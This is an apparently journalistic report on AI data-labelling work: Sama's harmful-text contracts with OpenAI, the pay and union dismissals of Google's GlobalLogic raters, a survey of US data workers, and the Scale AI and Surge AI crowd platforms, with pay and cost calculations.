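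Most of the 12 people on the buying side knew little about who labelled their data or how those annotators had been trained. Only one person's company regularly told annotators how their work had improved its model. Under these conditions, a client can easily mistake a flaw in its guidelines for careless annotation.

### Stable jobs with little room to advance

Compared with crowd work, these jobs provided a fixed salary, a computer, leave, and access to a pension and insurance. Annotators lost those benefits when they left, typically within 12 to 18 months. About a third of the 25 had lost a job because of the pandemic. One described companies that hired many people for a project and dismissed them when it ended.

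Annotators usually got their first promotion, to quality analyst, after about six months. Twenty-two of the 25 had been promoted at least once, but only two had risen above senior quality analyst. Wang and colleagues deliberately recruited people at different levels, so these proportions don't describe the whole industry. But a company with thousands of annotators and a small management team has few senior posts to offer. One annotator said that no employer had given her a raise without a promotion.

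Many annotators had taken the work as a way into AI engineering. One manager estimated that about 10% of annotators could move into technical jobs, and Wang and colleagues suspected the true figure was lower. Only one of the 25 had become a data scientist, and he credited online courses, not his annotation experience. Even skill at drawing precise boxes in one company's software did not transfer reliably to another's. Most annotators were still fairly positive about the work, and several were proud that AI systems depended on it.

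High turnover partly suited employers. Newcomers were cheaper, and some companies believed that regularly replacing workers kept the workforce diverse, although they kept recruiting the same kind of graduate. Preference labelling gives a vendor more reason to keep raters, because someone who leaves after a year takes their knowledge of the guidelines and past disputes with them.

### Sama's contracts with OpenAI

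Sama was based in San Francisco, employed people in Kenya, Uganda and India, and marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, examined its work for OpenAI. Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four employees from the project.

Sama's workers labelled harmful text for OpenAI, which wanted to train a program to recognise it. From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, and workers read them one at a time and labelled the kind of harm each described. OpenAI built the resulting detector into ChatGPT and also used such labels to help remove harmful text from training data. The work did not involve preference comparison, and the contractors who rated answers for InstructGPT were a separate group.

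OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. The junior labellers, called agents, earned a basic salary of about $170 a month and a bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material. After tax, an agent on nine-hour shifts took home at least $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 for exceeding every target. Quality analysts, who checked the agents' work, could earn up to $2. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Sama disputed the pay figures and said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most.

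The two sides also disagreed about the workload. Three employees said Sama expected them to read and label 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, while Sama said it asked for 70. A worker would have 7.7 minutes per passage at 70 a shift, but only 2.2 minutes at 250. An adult reads roughly 240 words a minute, so 2.2 minutes is enough to read about 520 words, with no time left to choose a label. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, so a worker could have reached 250 only by skimming or when most passages were short.

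The size of the contracts provides a rough check on the two rates. OpenAI said they came to about $150,000 in the end, which pays for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. In that time, workers would have labelled about 93,000 passages at Sama's rate, or between 200,000 and 333,000 at the rate the employees described. Perrigo reports tens of thousands of passages, which is closer to Sama's figure. But the employees' figure could still be right if several people labelled each passage, or if the teams regularly missed their targets.

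All four employees said the material had scarred them mentally. They described counselling as rare and unhelpful, because pressure to be productive left little time for it. Two said Sama offered only group sessions, and another said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual ones. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists individually or in groups at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. The company said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit content.

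The agreement ended eight months early. In February 2022, Sama began a pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI and delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50. A billing document listed some under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI had added illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI once its East African staff raised concerns. OpenAI said that it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the files. Four employees, however, remembered managers telling them that Sama was leaving because of a TIME article that month about its moderation work for Facebook.

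Sama moved most of the workers to other projects, where they lost the $70 bonus, and dismissed the rest. For an agent on the basic salary, the bonus had been 29% of regular pay. One worker recalled telling managers that the job, however disturbing, was how they supported their families.

Several parts of this arrangement apply directly to preference labelling on a floor. The client bought hours, the vendor organised teams and reviewers, and the workers depended on the client to settle unclear cases. In March 2022, a Sama worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character did not consent at first but later appeared to take part. Perrigo found no answer in the document. Trauma is a less widespread problem in preference labelling because most comparisons involve ordinary questions, but raters who test a model's safety also have to read harmful text.

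### What the client's $12.50 had to cover

On TIME's figures, the lowest-paid agents took home about 11% of the $12.50 hourly price. Sama said that the price also covered infrastructure and the pay and benefits of quality analysts and team leaders. Mercor, by comparison, passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, but they work without an office or full floor staff.

The table estimates those costs for a team of ten agents, two analysts and one team leader. The agents' and analysts' pay comes from TIME's figures. The team leader's $3 an hour, the 30% for tax and benefits, and the share of unbilled hours are invented.

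| Cost for each hour billed to the client | Amount |
|---|---|
| One agent's take-home pay | $1.40 |
| Share of two quality analysts at $2 an hour | $0.40 |
| Share of one team leader at $3 an hour | $0.30 |
| Tax, pension and insurance, at 30% of take-home pay | $0.63 |
| Paid hours that the client does not pay for, at 25% of the total | $0.91 |
| Left for all other costs and profit | $8.86 |

The remaining $8.86 has to pay for the office, computers, electricity, internet access, security and labelling software. It also covers counsellors, recruitment, senior managers, sales staff, company taxes and wages between contracts, and anything left is profit.

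Under these assumptions, everyone on the floor together costs $3.64, or 29% of the price. If the agents earned the middle of Sama's stated range and the other three earned the top, the cost would rise to about $6.45, roughly half the price. Supervision and review therefore account for only a small part of the gap between the price and an agent's pay.

Unbilled hours could explain more of it. OpenAI's $150,000 would buy 12,000 hours, or about 37 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 workers. That is less than half the working days between November and March, when Sama delivered its last batch. Some workers may have joined late or spent time on other projects. But if Sama was paying full salaries and billing only half the hours, the floor in the table would cost $5.46 per billed hour instead of $3.64.

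The contract was also small. At $8.86 an hour, 12,000 hours would leave about $106,000 for everything beyond the floor, and a few months of management and sales time in San Francisco could use up much of that. Nobody outside the company can tell how much was profit without seeing Sama's accounts. Sama could still have paid much higher wages at the contract price. Paying each agent another dollar an hour would have cost about $1.73 per billed hour under the table's assumptions, or 14% of the price.

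### Sama's last years

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all work on text and content moderation and focus on labelling images. It gave up a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook, which eliminated about 200 jobs in Nairobi. That May, more than 150 moderators who had worked for Meta, ByteDance or OpenAI formed a union, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Sama also invited scrutiny that year from Fairwork, a project that judges companies against minimum standards for working conditions. Fairwork (2025) published a follow-up assessment of Sama's sites in Kenya and Uganda.

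Sama continued to do other work for Meta. In April 2026, Meta ended a major contract, and Sama issued redundancy notices to 1,108 people in Nairobi. Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Booth (2026), in *Kenyan firm sacks more than 1,000 workers after losing Meta contract*, reported that the workers, many of whom had been training AI systems, received six days' notice. The month before, other reports had said that some Kenyan annotators had to view footage from Meta's smart glasses of people having sex or using the toilet. Sama promised counselling and help with the transition, and said it would continue with data annotation and model evaluation, according to TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*.

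The redundancies show that a floor can offer only limited protection against idle time. An employer pays workers through a quiet afternoon, but it can dismiss them when a large client leaves. At the OpenAI agents' old basic salary of $170 a month, keeping 1,108 idle workers on the payroll would have cost about $188,000 a month in salaries alone. Some of those who lost their jobs had not worked on the Meta contract. Sama said only that "a significant number" of them had, according to TechMoran's *Sama to Lay Off Over 1,100 Workers in Nairobi*.

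Seven months later, Sama told its creditors that it was closing down and selling its assets, and blamed lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). At the time of the April redundancies, 185 former moderators were still seeking compensation in the Kenyan courts (ITWeb, *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts*).

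## Google's raters at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic, a Californian engineering company owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi, supplies Google with raters based in the United States. They work paid hours in teams with leaders, time targets and accuracy scores, much like the annotators in Nairobi and India. But they grade and rewrite chatbot answers, and many have a master's degree or a doctorate. GlobalLogic has publicly said almost nothing about the programme, so most of the evidence comes from raters, their union and reporters who interviewed them.

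### Generalists and super raters

GlobalLogic's generalist raters had judged Google's search results for years, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. In 2023 GlobalLogic added a second grade, "super raters", for Google's AI products. These raters reviewed, edited and rewrote answers from the Gemini chatbot and from AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results.

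Ricardo Levario was one of the first 25. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how he left elementary schools after almost a decade and heard from a LinkedIn recruiter looking for teachers. He graded and rewrote answers and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it later used staffing agencies to find more. It eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters, including writers and people from creative fields, according to *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. The two grades together had about 1,800 raters in January 2025 and 1,400 that May. A union organiser estimated that Google might use as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

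Fraizer reports that super raters did the same kind of work as generalists but earned more because they usually had advanced degrees. Generalists received increasingly complex tasks, often without a raise. One data worker with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that recruiters had wanted experts in particular areas of biology, but that people without advanced degrees ended up doing the same work.

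A rater's degree improves a label only when the task calls for that expertise. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers if they lacked the "critical expertise" to judge them. In late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A history graduate comparing two answers about a drug dose, for example, can tell which is clearer but not which dose is right. If she picks the clearer answer and its dose is wrong, her choice trains the reward model to score that answer higher.

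### Five minutes a task

Many rating tasks come with an average estimated time, which raters call the AET. A fact-checker who worked at GlobalLogic through the staffing firm Digitive said she had five minutes for each task, all day, and that managers monitored her times closely. At that pace, a rater finishes 12 tasks an hour, or 96 in an eight-hour day. If an answer contains ten factual claims, the rater has 30 seconds for each, including time to read the answer and enter a verdict.

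The pressure to work faster came partly from competition for Google's business. Another Digitive worker recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all rating projects for Google told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet won the project.

GlobalLogic also expected 97% accuracy from at least some raters, which allows about three errors in a day of 96 tasks. A rater in Texas said the training was almost non-existent and the written guidance did not cover the range of answers people had to judge. Content moderators had the same target and, Fraizer reports, were forbidden to ask each other too many questions, whereas the Indian annotators could ask a neighbour.

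Andrew Lauzon, a super rater, said in an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity that managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, because independent research took too long. This undermines the check, because if Gemini has learned a false date, it is likely to give the same date when a rater asks, and the rater will approve the error. Using a different model would help only where the two models make different mistakes.

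### What the raters earned

Reports of the raters' pay seem to conflict. The most detailed figures come from a survey that raters ran themselves and attached to the Alphabet Workers Union's list of demands, the *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*. WIRED's figures, which Goreja repeats, are higher for one group of super raters.

| Group | Hourly pay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists without a promotion | $16.00 to $19.57, average $17.47 | Alphabet Workers Union |
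| All super raters | $20 to $30, average $21.85 | Alphabet Workers Union |
| Super raters employed by GlobalLogic | $28 to $32 | Goreja |
| Super raters employed by subcontractors | $18 to $22 | Goreja |

Both sets can be right if the higher rates went mainly to a minority who joined early. The letter says some super raters hired in 2023 started at $28 to $32. Later recruits came largely through agencies and earned less. If the first group averaged $30 and the second $20, the midpoints of WIRED's two ranges, an overall average of $21.85 means about 19% of super raters were on the higher rate. This fits one WIRED interviewee's estimate that nearly 80% of her colleagues were on contract, and Fraizer's report that agency workers earned around two-thirds as much as their coworkers.

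At 12 tasks an hour, wages come to $2.50 a task for a super rater paid $30 an hour, $1.67 for a super rater paid $20, and $1.33 for a generalist paid $16. Nobody has published a comparison of how accurate the different grades of rater are, so the cost per usable label is unknown.

AWU-CWA and TechEquity count at least seven staffing subcontractors, based on confidential union records, and suggest that GlobalLogic may make them bid against each other. In their letter, the raters, by contrast, note that wages are mostly the same across the agencies and suggest that the agencies may be coordinating pay. A simpler explanation is that GlobalLogic pays every agency a similar hourly rate, which would leave each with about the same amount for wages.

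Full employees had sick leave, holiday pay and vacation. GlobalLogic's own temporary staff had only sick leave, and agency workers had only what local law required. Levario was classed as temporary for a year. According to the letter, there were six unpaid days over Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, which would cost a super rater on average pay about $1,050.

About 70% of the raters who answered a question about promotions said theirs had come without a raise. Some raters turned down positions as reviewers or team leads because the pay did not justify the extra work.

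The letter does not give the number of people who took part. Its rounded percentages for raises are possible only if at least 124 people answered that question, about 7% of the raters at the time. Raters unhappy with their pay may also have been more likely to answer. The lowest and highest pay rates are more reliable than the averages, because one accurate report is enough to establish each.

### The union drive

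Some raters began forming private groups in late 2023 and sought ties with the Alphabet Workers Union, Outlook Business reports. The union, part of the Communications Workers of America (CWA), accepts contractors as well as employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In July 2024 GlobalLogic ordered raters back to the office, which was hardest on people with disabilities, people caring for relatives and those who couldn't afford the change. The order can't have covered everyone, because GlobalLogic raters who answered a survey in 2025 were still working from home.

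On 21 January 2025, Levario and other members used the company's social channels to send all 1,800 raters a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later GlobalLogic restricted the use of those channels. In a recorded meeting, a manager encouraged raters to share jokes and memes but said talk of money and days off was not "work-appropriate". Levario sent a whistleblower complaint to Hitachi the next day. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job. GlobalLogic told him he had violated the new policy, according to Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*.

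Fraizer reports that union membership then tripled. Another super rater, Michael Bailey, heard that his team's workload was going up and remarked that laid-off colleagues could have helped. Managers called him to a disciplinary meeting, which he recorded with their consent and shared in a private chat for union members. A team leader got into the chat and saw the recording, and GlobalLogic fired Bailey too. It fired a third worker after she warned colleagues that taking on management duties could affect their right to join the union.

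In April the raters published their demands for standard pay bands, paid leave for everyone and a clear route to permanent jobs.

### The August dismissals

More than 200 raters lost their jobs in August 2025. Lauzon, who had joined in March 2024, received his termination email on 15 August. When he asked why, GlobalLogic said the project was ramping down. Workers allege that the dismissals were part of a broader effort to silence protests over pay and conditions, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025).

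The company's explanation is plausible. It had already laid off hundreds of people in the first months of the year, and another 200 would be about one in seven of the raters who remained in May. But a smaller project explains only why GlobalLogic cut jobs. Managers could still have used the cuts to remove union members, and Lauzon was one. Testing the allegation would require records from both the company and the union, to compare the share of members among those who lost their jobs with the share among those who stayed.

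Google responded that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the raters and were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment to Fraizer and had not commented on WIRED's findings when Goreja wrote.

The disputes went to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. A charge filed there is only an accusation. If investigators find merit in it, the agency can prosecute the employer before its own judges, who can order the employer to reinstate workers with back pay but can't award punitive damages.

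The union filed the first charge, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), on 18 February, alleging that the companies retaliated and imposed coercive rules. A second, NLRB's *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer* (2025), followed on 7 March and added an allegation of surveillance. On 30 May the union filed a third, over a discharge. The NLRB lists it under the same name as the first. An individual in Florida filed the fourth, NLRB's *Global Logic Inc* (2025), that December, alleging retaliation and coercive rules.

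The latest available records show no published decision in any of the four cases. The first two were still open in late 2025, the third in April 2026 and the fourth in late November 2026. Part of the delay may be because the agency's board lost the quorum it needs to decide cases after President Trump fired a member in January 2025. The board had a quorum again by December 2026, under Republican leadership, according to OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia*.

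None of the four charges names Google as an employer. In April 2026 the board ruled that Google must bargain with a different group of contract staff, whom it employs jointly with the consulting firm Accenture. Google can challenge that ruling in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Fraizer points out that even if GlobalLogic's raters won a contract, Google could stop buying from GlobalLogic.

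### Ratings that train an automatic rater

WIRED also reported that internal documents suggested GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a Google system that could do their job. A Digitive worker on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the team had rated "AI tasks that were literally about rating AI tasks".

A system that could judge each new model's answers would directly reduce the need for human raters. The developer could have the system and people judge the same answers, then give the system the kinds of task on which they nearly always agree. If the system handled 60% of the tasks, a floor of 1,400 raters would need only 560 for the same work.

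The published accounts of the documents don't show that automation caused the August dismissals. A developer can test an automated rating system for a long time before relying on it, and Google could have cut the work for other reasons. But the raters had good reason to worry, because their labels would be the most useful data for training a system that replaced them.

### The "Ghost Workers" survey

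Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them, for about an hour each, to learn whether conditions like these were common across the United States. They tried the questions on union members first, then shared the survey on social media and through networks of workers. Their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* was open to adults in the United States who had done data work for AI systems in the previous six months. They told respondents that the results would support organisations trying to build worker power.

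Respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. About 52% believed they were training AI to replace other workers, and 36% to replace themselves.

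*New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the Alphabet Workers Union's press release for the study, repeats a finding that 87% of respondents were "regularly" assigned tasks they lacked training for. This overstates the result, because the 87% is everyone except the 13% who said it never happened. In that group, 46% of all respondents said it happened several times a week or more, and 37% said it happened sometimes, meaning at least once a month. The study also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another.

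The larger problem is that nobody knows how many data workers there are or how those who answered differ from the rest. A random sample of 160 would put the share on public assistance within about seven points of 25%, but this sample was not random. If people on public assistance were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share would be 14%.

The mix of employers also affects the survey's median. If one vendor pays everyone $14 an hour and another pays everyone $21, the median is whichever rate most respondents earn. The survey's $15 median is a poor measure of pay at GlobalLogic. It is below even the lowest rate that raters there reported, probably because many respondents worked for vendors such as Telus, where one rater put pay at $12 to $14.

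The union has an interest in the answers, but its involvement gave the researchers access to people who feared losing their jobs if they spoke openly. Their accounts can establish that a practice exists, and an employer could check many of them against its payroll. Comparisons within the sample are somewhat more reliable than the overall percentages, as long as discontented people were about equally likely to answer in each group. For example, 56% of independent contractors said they had gone unpaid for training, compared with 10% of full-time employees.

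The answers about waiting suggest that raters who are employees are not always paid for idle time. In the sample, 30% were paid for waiting, 15% were not expected to wait for tasks and at most 23% were contractors. That leaves about a third, all of them employees who did not report any pay for the hours they spent waiting.

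## Scale AI and Surge AI, two crowd platforms

Scale AI and Surge AI, both based in San Francisco, run some of the largest crowd platforms for preference data. Scale AI built Remotasks, mainly for labelling images, and later Outlier, for work on language models. Surge AI recruits through a site called DataAnnotation, where Surge's name does not appear.

### From an order to a finished label

Signing up for Outlier takes 30 to 90 minutes, according to Outlier's *Frequently asked questions*, and includes skill tests and an identity check. Each project then has its own guidelines and assessment tasks, and raters start earning only when they begin work for the client. Outlier pays by the hour or by the task, depending on the project.

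Suppose a developer orders 20,000 comparisons of Spanish answers to chemistry questions. The platform invites 2,000 registered people who speak Spanish and have a chemistry degree. If 500 of them pass the project's test, the platform opens the queue to all 500. Each rater claims a task, and if they don't finish it before a timer runs out, someone else can claim it. A finished label goes to a reviewer, often another contractor, who approves it, corrects it or sends it back. At ten minutes a comparison, the raters need an average of less than seven hours each to complete the order. The queue is then empty, and up to 1,500 people have taken an unpaid test without getting any work.

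Remotasks had a similar structure, according to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022). For some orders, Scale's software drafted labels for workers to correct. For others, one layer of workers labelled the data and another reviewed it. Pay depended on speed and accuracy.

Platforms also hide test items with known answers among raters' tasks. Sacra's *Surge AI*, a profile written for investors, describes how Surge tracks each rater's accuracy on such items, agreement with other raters and trust rating. Surge's software sends doubtful labels to someone else.

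Hidden tests take a long time to identify a bad rater. If one task in 20 is a test, the platform has only five results after 100 tasks. Suppose it keeps everyone who gets at least four right. A careful rater who is right 90% of the time has a 92% chance of passing, but a careless one who is right 60% of the time has a 34% chance. After 400 tasks there are 20 results, and with a pass mark of 16 the careful rater's chance is 96% and the careless rater's is 5%. By then the careless rater has delivered 380 real labels, and the platform has removed about one in 23 careful raters.

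Raters who lose their accounts by mistake can find it hard to get them back. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who labels data for the platform Appen, told MIT Technology Review that she had lost access for giving "dishonest answers". Customer service confirmed that this was an administrative error, but restoring her account took months of messages. Suspended Appen workers also lose any earnings they have not yet withdrawn.

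For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One rater in India had earned $20 to $30 by comparing pairs of chatbot answers for about three days, but Outlier suspended the account for a breach of policy and paid nothing. When the reporters asked Outlier about accusations of wage theft, the company replied but did not answer their specific questions.

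The interviews also describe how Outlier times its raters. An on-screen clock records their work, and they have to pause it to go to the toilet. The rate drops if a task overruns its limit, and on some projects a task that overruns too far pays nothing. Suppose a task allows one hour at $15 and another half-hour at half that rate. A rater who takes 90 minutes earns $18.75, or $12.50 an hour, while one who takes 91 minutes earns nothing. Raters close to the limit have a strong reason to submit whatever they have, and this is most likely to happen on the hardest comparisons.

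Raters also complained about a lack of tasks. A worker in Portugal sometimes received an email about new tasks at one in the morning, and the tasks were gone by the time they woke up. A large pool of raters can help a platform finish an order quickly and may also impress clients. A reporting project supported by the Pulitzer Center accuses another platform, Mindrift, of trying to win contracts with technology companies by hiring large numbers of people despite having limited work for them.

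### Remotasks and its closures

Scale launched Remotasks in 2017 and first looked for workers in the Philippines and Kenya, where many people speak English and wages are low. Former employees put the number of Filipino workers at 10,000 or more, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In 2019 Scale began recruiting heavily in Venezuela, where many educated people had internet access but no job after an economic collapse.

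A year later, Scale invited some Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, which promised extra training, minimum hourly pay and bonuses. This brought the work closer to a managed floor. Workers complained that the system undercounted their hours. Scale stopped paying for time beyond 60 hours a week, cut bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme that April, telling workers that it had been an experiment.

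Scale said Venezuelans on the ordinary version of Remotasks earned an average of just over 90 cents an hour. A reporter for MIT Technology Review opened an account and earned 11 cents in two hours, completing a tutorial and 20 tasks priced at a cent each. Her earnings give an idea of how little a newcomer could make, but one beginner's two hours can't disprove Scale's average.

In March 2024 Scale cut off Remotasks workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. It also blocked new sign-ups in Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam, according to Jon Gold's summary of a Rest of World investigation. Many workers found out only when they tried to log in. Kenyan users received an email announcing the end of operations in their location "effective immediately", as quoted in TechMoran's *Remotasks Shuts Down Operations in Kenya, Leaving Gig Workers Jobless* (2024). A month earlier, Kenya's president had told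 an international summit in Dubai about a young man who earned his living on the site, Pulse Kenya reported.

Scale told Rest of World that it had closed the sites for "enhanced security protocols" and blamed the lack of notice on an administrative error. According to Rojas, in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, it later told AFP that it had closed Kenyan accounts because their owners broke its rules, and that it had paid for all completed work. Kenyan workers say that Scale left them unpaid. Individual breaches can't explain why everyone in a country lost access at once, so the security explanation is more plausible, though Scale has published no evidence for it. Okinyi (2024), in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers*, puts the number of closed accounts in African countries in the thousands. These contractors received no notice, whereas Sama's workers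 in Nairobi received six days' notice when their jobs ended in 2026.

### Outlier

Scale created Outlier in 2023 and moved its language-model work there. An anonymous rater who had started on Remotasks complained in Glassdoor's *Obnoxious* (2024) that people had to start from scratch on Outlier. The rater could spend an hour trying to get work and find only five minutes of it.

The available worker numbers come from Scale itself. In September 2025 its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said that hundreds of thousands of people supplied it with training data. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree and 15% had a doctorate, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, told AlgorithmWatch that tens of thousands of contributors had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in the past year. If both are right, most people in Scale's network probably earned little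 or nothing from Outlier that year. Zhu's figures are also too vague to show typical earnings, since the average could be anywhere from about $2,000 to $50,000.

Rojas found that Outlier has advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in subjects such as biology. John, a graduate in Brighton who spoke to AlgorithmWatch, started at $15, slightly above the British minimum wage at the time. In three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, which reduced his pay to $11.25 an hour. Other raters estimated their hourly pay, including unpaid time, at about $4 in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany.

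Scale says that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. This can be true of the advertised rates even if the workers' estimates are right, because the workers may be counting unpaid hours that Scale leaves out. But someone paid $15 an hour would have to spend two unpaid hours for every paid one to average $5 an hour, so the lowest estimates probably come from people who spent a lot of time training for projects that gave them little work.

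### Spam and leaked instructions

Large-scale recruitment makes it easy for people to join without doing the work properly. Between March 2023 and April 2024, Scale ran a programme called Bulba Experts to train Google's chatbot, then named Bard. According to internal documents obtained by Inc. and described by Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with "spam", including gibberish, false information and text generated by a chatbot. An unnamed former contributor said the programme had no authentication at first. In a statement quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), Scale replied that it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery.

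Outsiders can't check how much spam reached Google. Even if Scale caught all of it, reviewers spent time on work that the entry test should have prevented. A worker can also pass the test and let someone else use the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in verified European accounts, which give people in poorer countries access to higher pay. Such accounts are especially attractive where platforms refuse local applicants. *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* (Okeke, 2026) reports that Nigerians can't join the most valuable platforms.

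Platforms also have to send each client's instructions to large numbers of people working on their own computers. Outlier uses project names such as Cabbage Patch to hide the client's identity, and its raters sign confidentiality agreements. But Scale kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider reviewed 85 of them, containing thousands of pages about work for Google, Meta and xAI. At least seven were confidential Google manuals that described particular weaknesses in Bard and how contractors should address them.

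Surge had a similar problem. In July 2025 two documents meant for its raters leaked, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors. One contained safety guidelines for chatbots, and the other listed websites to use or avoid when training Anthropic's model, Claude. Instructions like these can show a competitor what a developer is trying to improve.

### Meta's investment in Scale

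In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its own AI work. The shares carried no votes, but other developers using Scale now had to share their plans with a supplier nearly half-owned by a competitor. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* points out that customers give a vendor answers from unreleased models, grading criteria and information about what they intend to build.

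Sacra reports that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year, equal to 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue, but pulled back. Within a week of the deal, OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Contrary Research reports that Microsoft and xAI also ended their contracts, and that rivals such as Surge and Mercor took on much of the work. About a month after the deal, Scale laid off roughly 14% of its staff.

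Scale still told Forbes that its revenue had risen from $870 million in 2024 to just under $1 billion in 2025, though it had expected $2 billion. Using the actual figure lowers the rough total for the main vendors from $6.3 billion to about $5.3 billion. Scale did not say how much of its revenue came from Meta, or how much it had earned before the other clients left, so its data business may have fallen sharply even though total revenue rose.

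Since then Scale has focused on building AI applications for companies and governments. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, a former Google Cloud executive, as chief executive. Dina (2026) reported in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* that applications were on track to bring in more revenue than its data business within 18 months. Scale had more than 1,300 employees in May 2026, according to Axios (2026).

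In early December 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that provides data to AI developers. A spokesperson quoted in Faisal's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (2026) said that Scale was still investing in that business. The article lists OpenAI and Google among the companies the team helps, which conflicts with the reports that both had left. Either they returned for some projects or the description is out of date. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) lists Meta, Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of Defense as clients. It also describes Wang as both Scale's chairman and Meta's chief AI officer, so the original conflict of interest remains.

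### Surge AI and DataAnnotation

Edwin Chen founded Surge in 2020 after working on content moderation and recommendation systems at Twitter, Google and Facebook. He funded it from his savings and had raised no outside money by August 2026, so Surge has no public accounts and few investors to inform. In 2023 it did not reply to questions about whether it owned DataAnnotation. Most of what is known about Surge comes from company statements, workers and investor profiles, which sometimes differ widely.

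Applicants to DataAnnotation take tests that imitate the work they would do. Once accepted, they face hidden quizzes, manual reviews and software that monitors their performance. In August 2026 the site advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Sacra puts pay at 30 to 40 cents per working minute, or $18 to $24 an hour. That may be an older rate, or average pay may be lower than advertised. Anthropic, one of Surge's clients, told AFP that it requires its contractors to pay raters at least $16 an hour.

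The table compares the two companies, using each one's own revenue figure.

| | Scale AI | Surge AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workers on the platform | Hundreds of thousands, according to its interim chief executive | About 50,000, according to Sacra, or more than 1 million, according to Contrary Research |
| Staff in 2024 | About 1,000 | 250, including part-time staff and consultants |
| Revenue in 2024 | $870 million | $1.2 billion |
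| Revenue per member of staff | $870,000 | $4.8 million |
| Reported hourly rates for language-model work | $15 to $50 | $18 to $150 |

The two estimates of Surge's workforce differ by a factor of 20. The larger probably counts everyone who has registered and the smaller only active raters, but neither profile gives its method. Sacra also gives a lower figure for full-time employees, 130. On either count, Surge has far too few employees to supervise its raters individually. Many of Scale's staff worked on applications and government projects, so its lower revenue per employee doesn't prove that it supervised raters more closely.

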